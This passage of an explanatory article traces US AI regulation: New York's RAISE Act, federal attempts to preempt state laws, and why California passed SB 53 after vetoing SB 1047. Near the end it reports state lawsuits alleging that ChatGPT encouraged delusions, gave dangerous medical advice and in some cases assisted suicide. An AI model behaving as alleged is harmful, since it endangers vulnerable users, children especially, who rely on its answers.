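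New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

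Republicans in Washington tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the effect depends on judges and on how many states back down. Congress has been slower to agree on its own rules, and Amodei was still asking for federal rules in November 2026.

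### What moved the lawmakers

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and when he signed SB 53, 50% were. Public concern therefore cannot explain why California rejected one bill and accepted the other. SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest, which were the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the power to sue a careless developer for mass harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and academics whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto had recommended much of what it contains. Lobbying seems to have decided how strict the law would be. New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts in the same way after both houses had passed it.

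Distrust may have helped get any law passed at all. In the YouGov survey, 71% of Americans, including 68% of Republicans, wanted the government involved in AI, and a senator had little to gain by voting to protect AI companies from state laws. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 American survey, people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions, while those who saw more risk or trusted the government more were more likely to support them. These are correlations, and someone who dislikes regulation in general might trust companies for that reason.

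But distrust puts little pressure on politicians when voters don't know whom to reward. In October, 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or had no view, compared with 20% on immigration. The industry can outspend its opponents on an issue where so many voters favor neither party.

Both state laws came before the incidents of 2026, so the incidents cannot have prompted them. The incidents matter more in court. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Florida had sued the company in June, before the break-in, and eight more states followed in October. Those nine states' complaints concern ChatGPT's conversations with users. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented the product as safe, especially for children, while it encouraged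 delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

The attorneys general are trying to prove deception, the approach that worked for New Mexico against Meta. Voters elect most attorneys general, and a lawsuit against an unpopular company is good politics, so public distrust probably made them readier to sue. But to have a case, they needed the transcripts of what ChatGPT said to its users and OpenAI's own descriptions of the product as safe.
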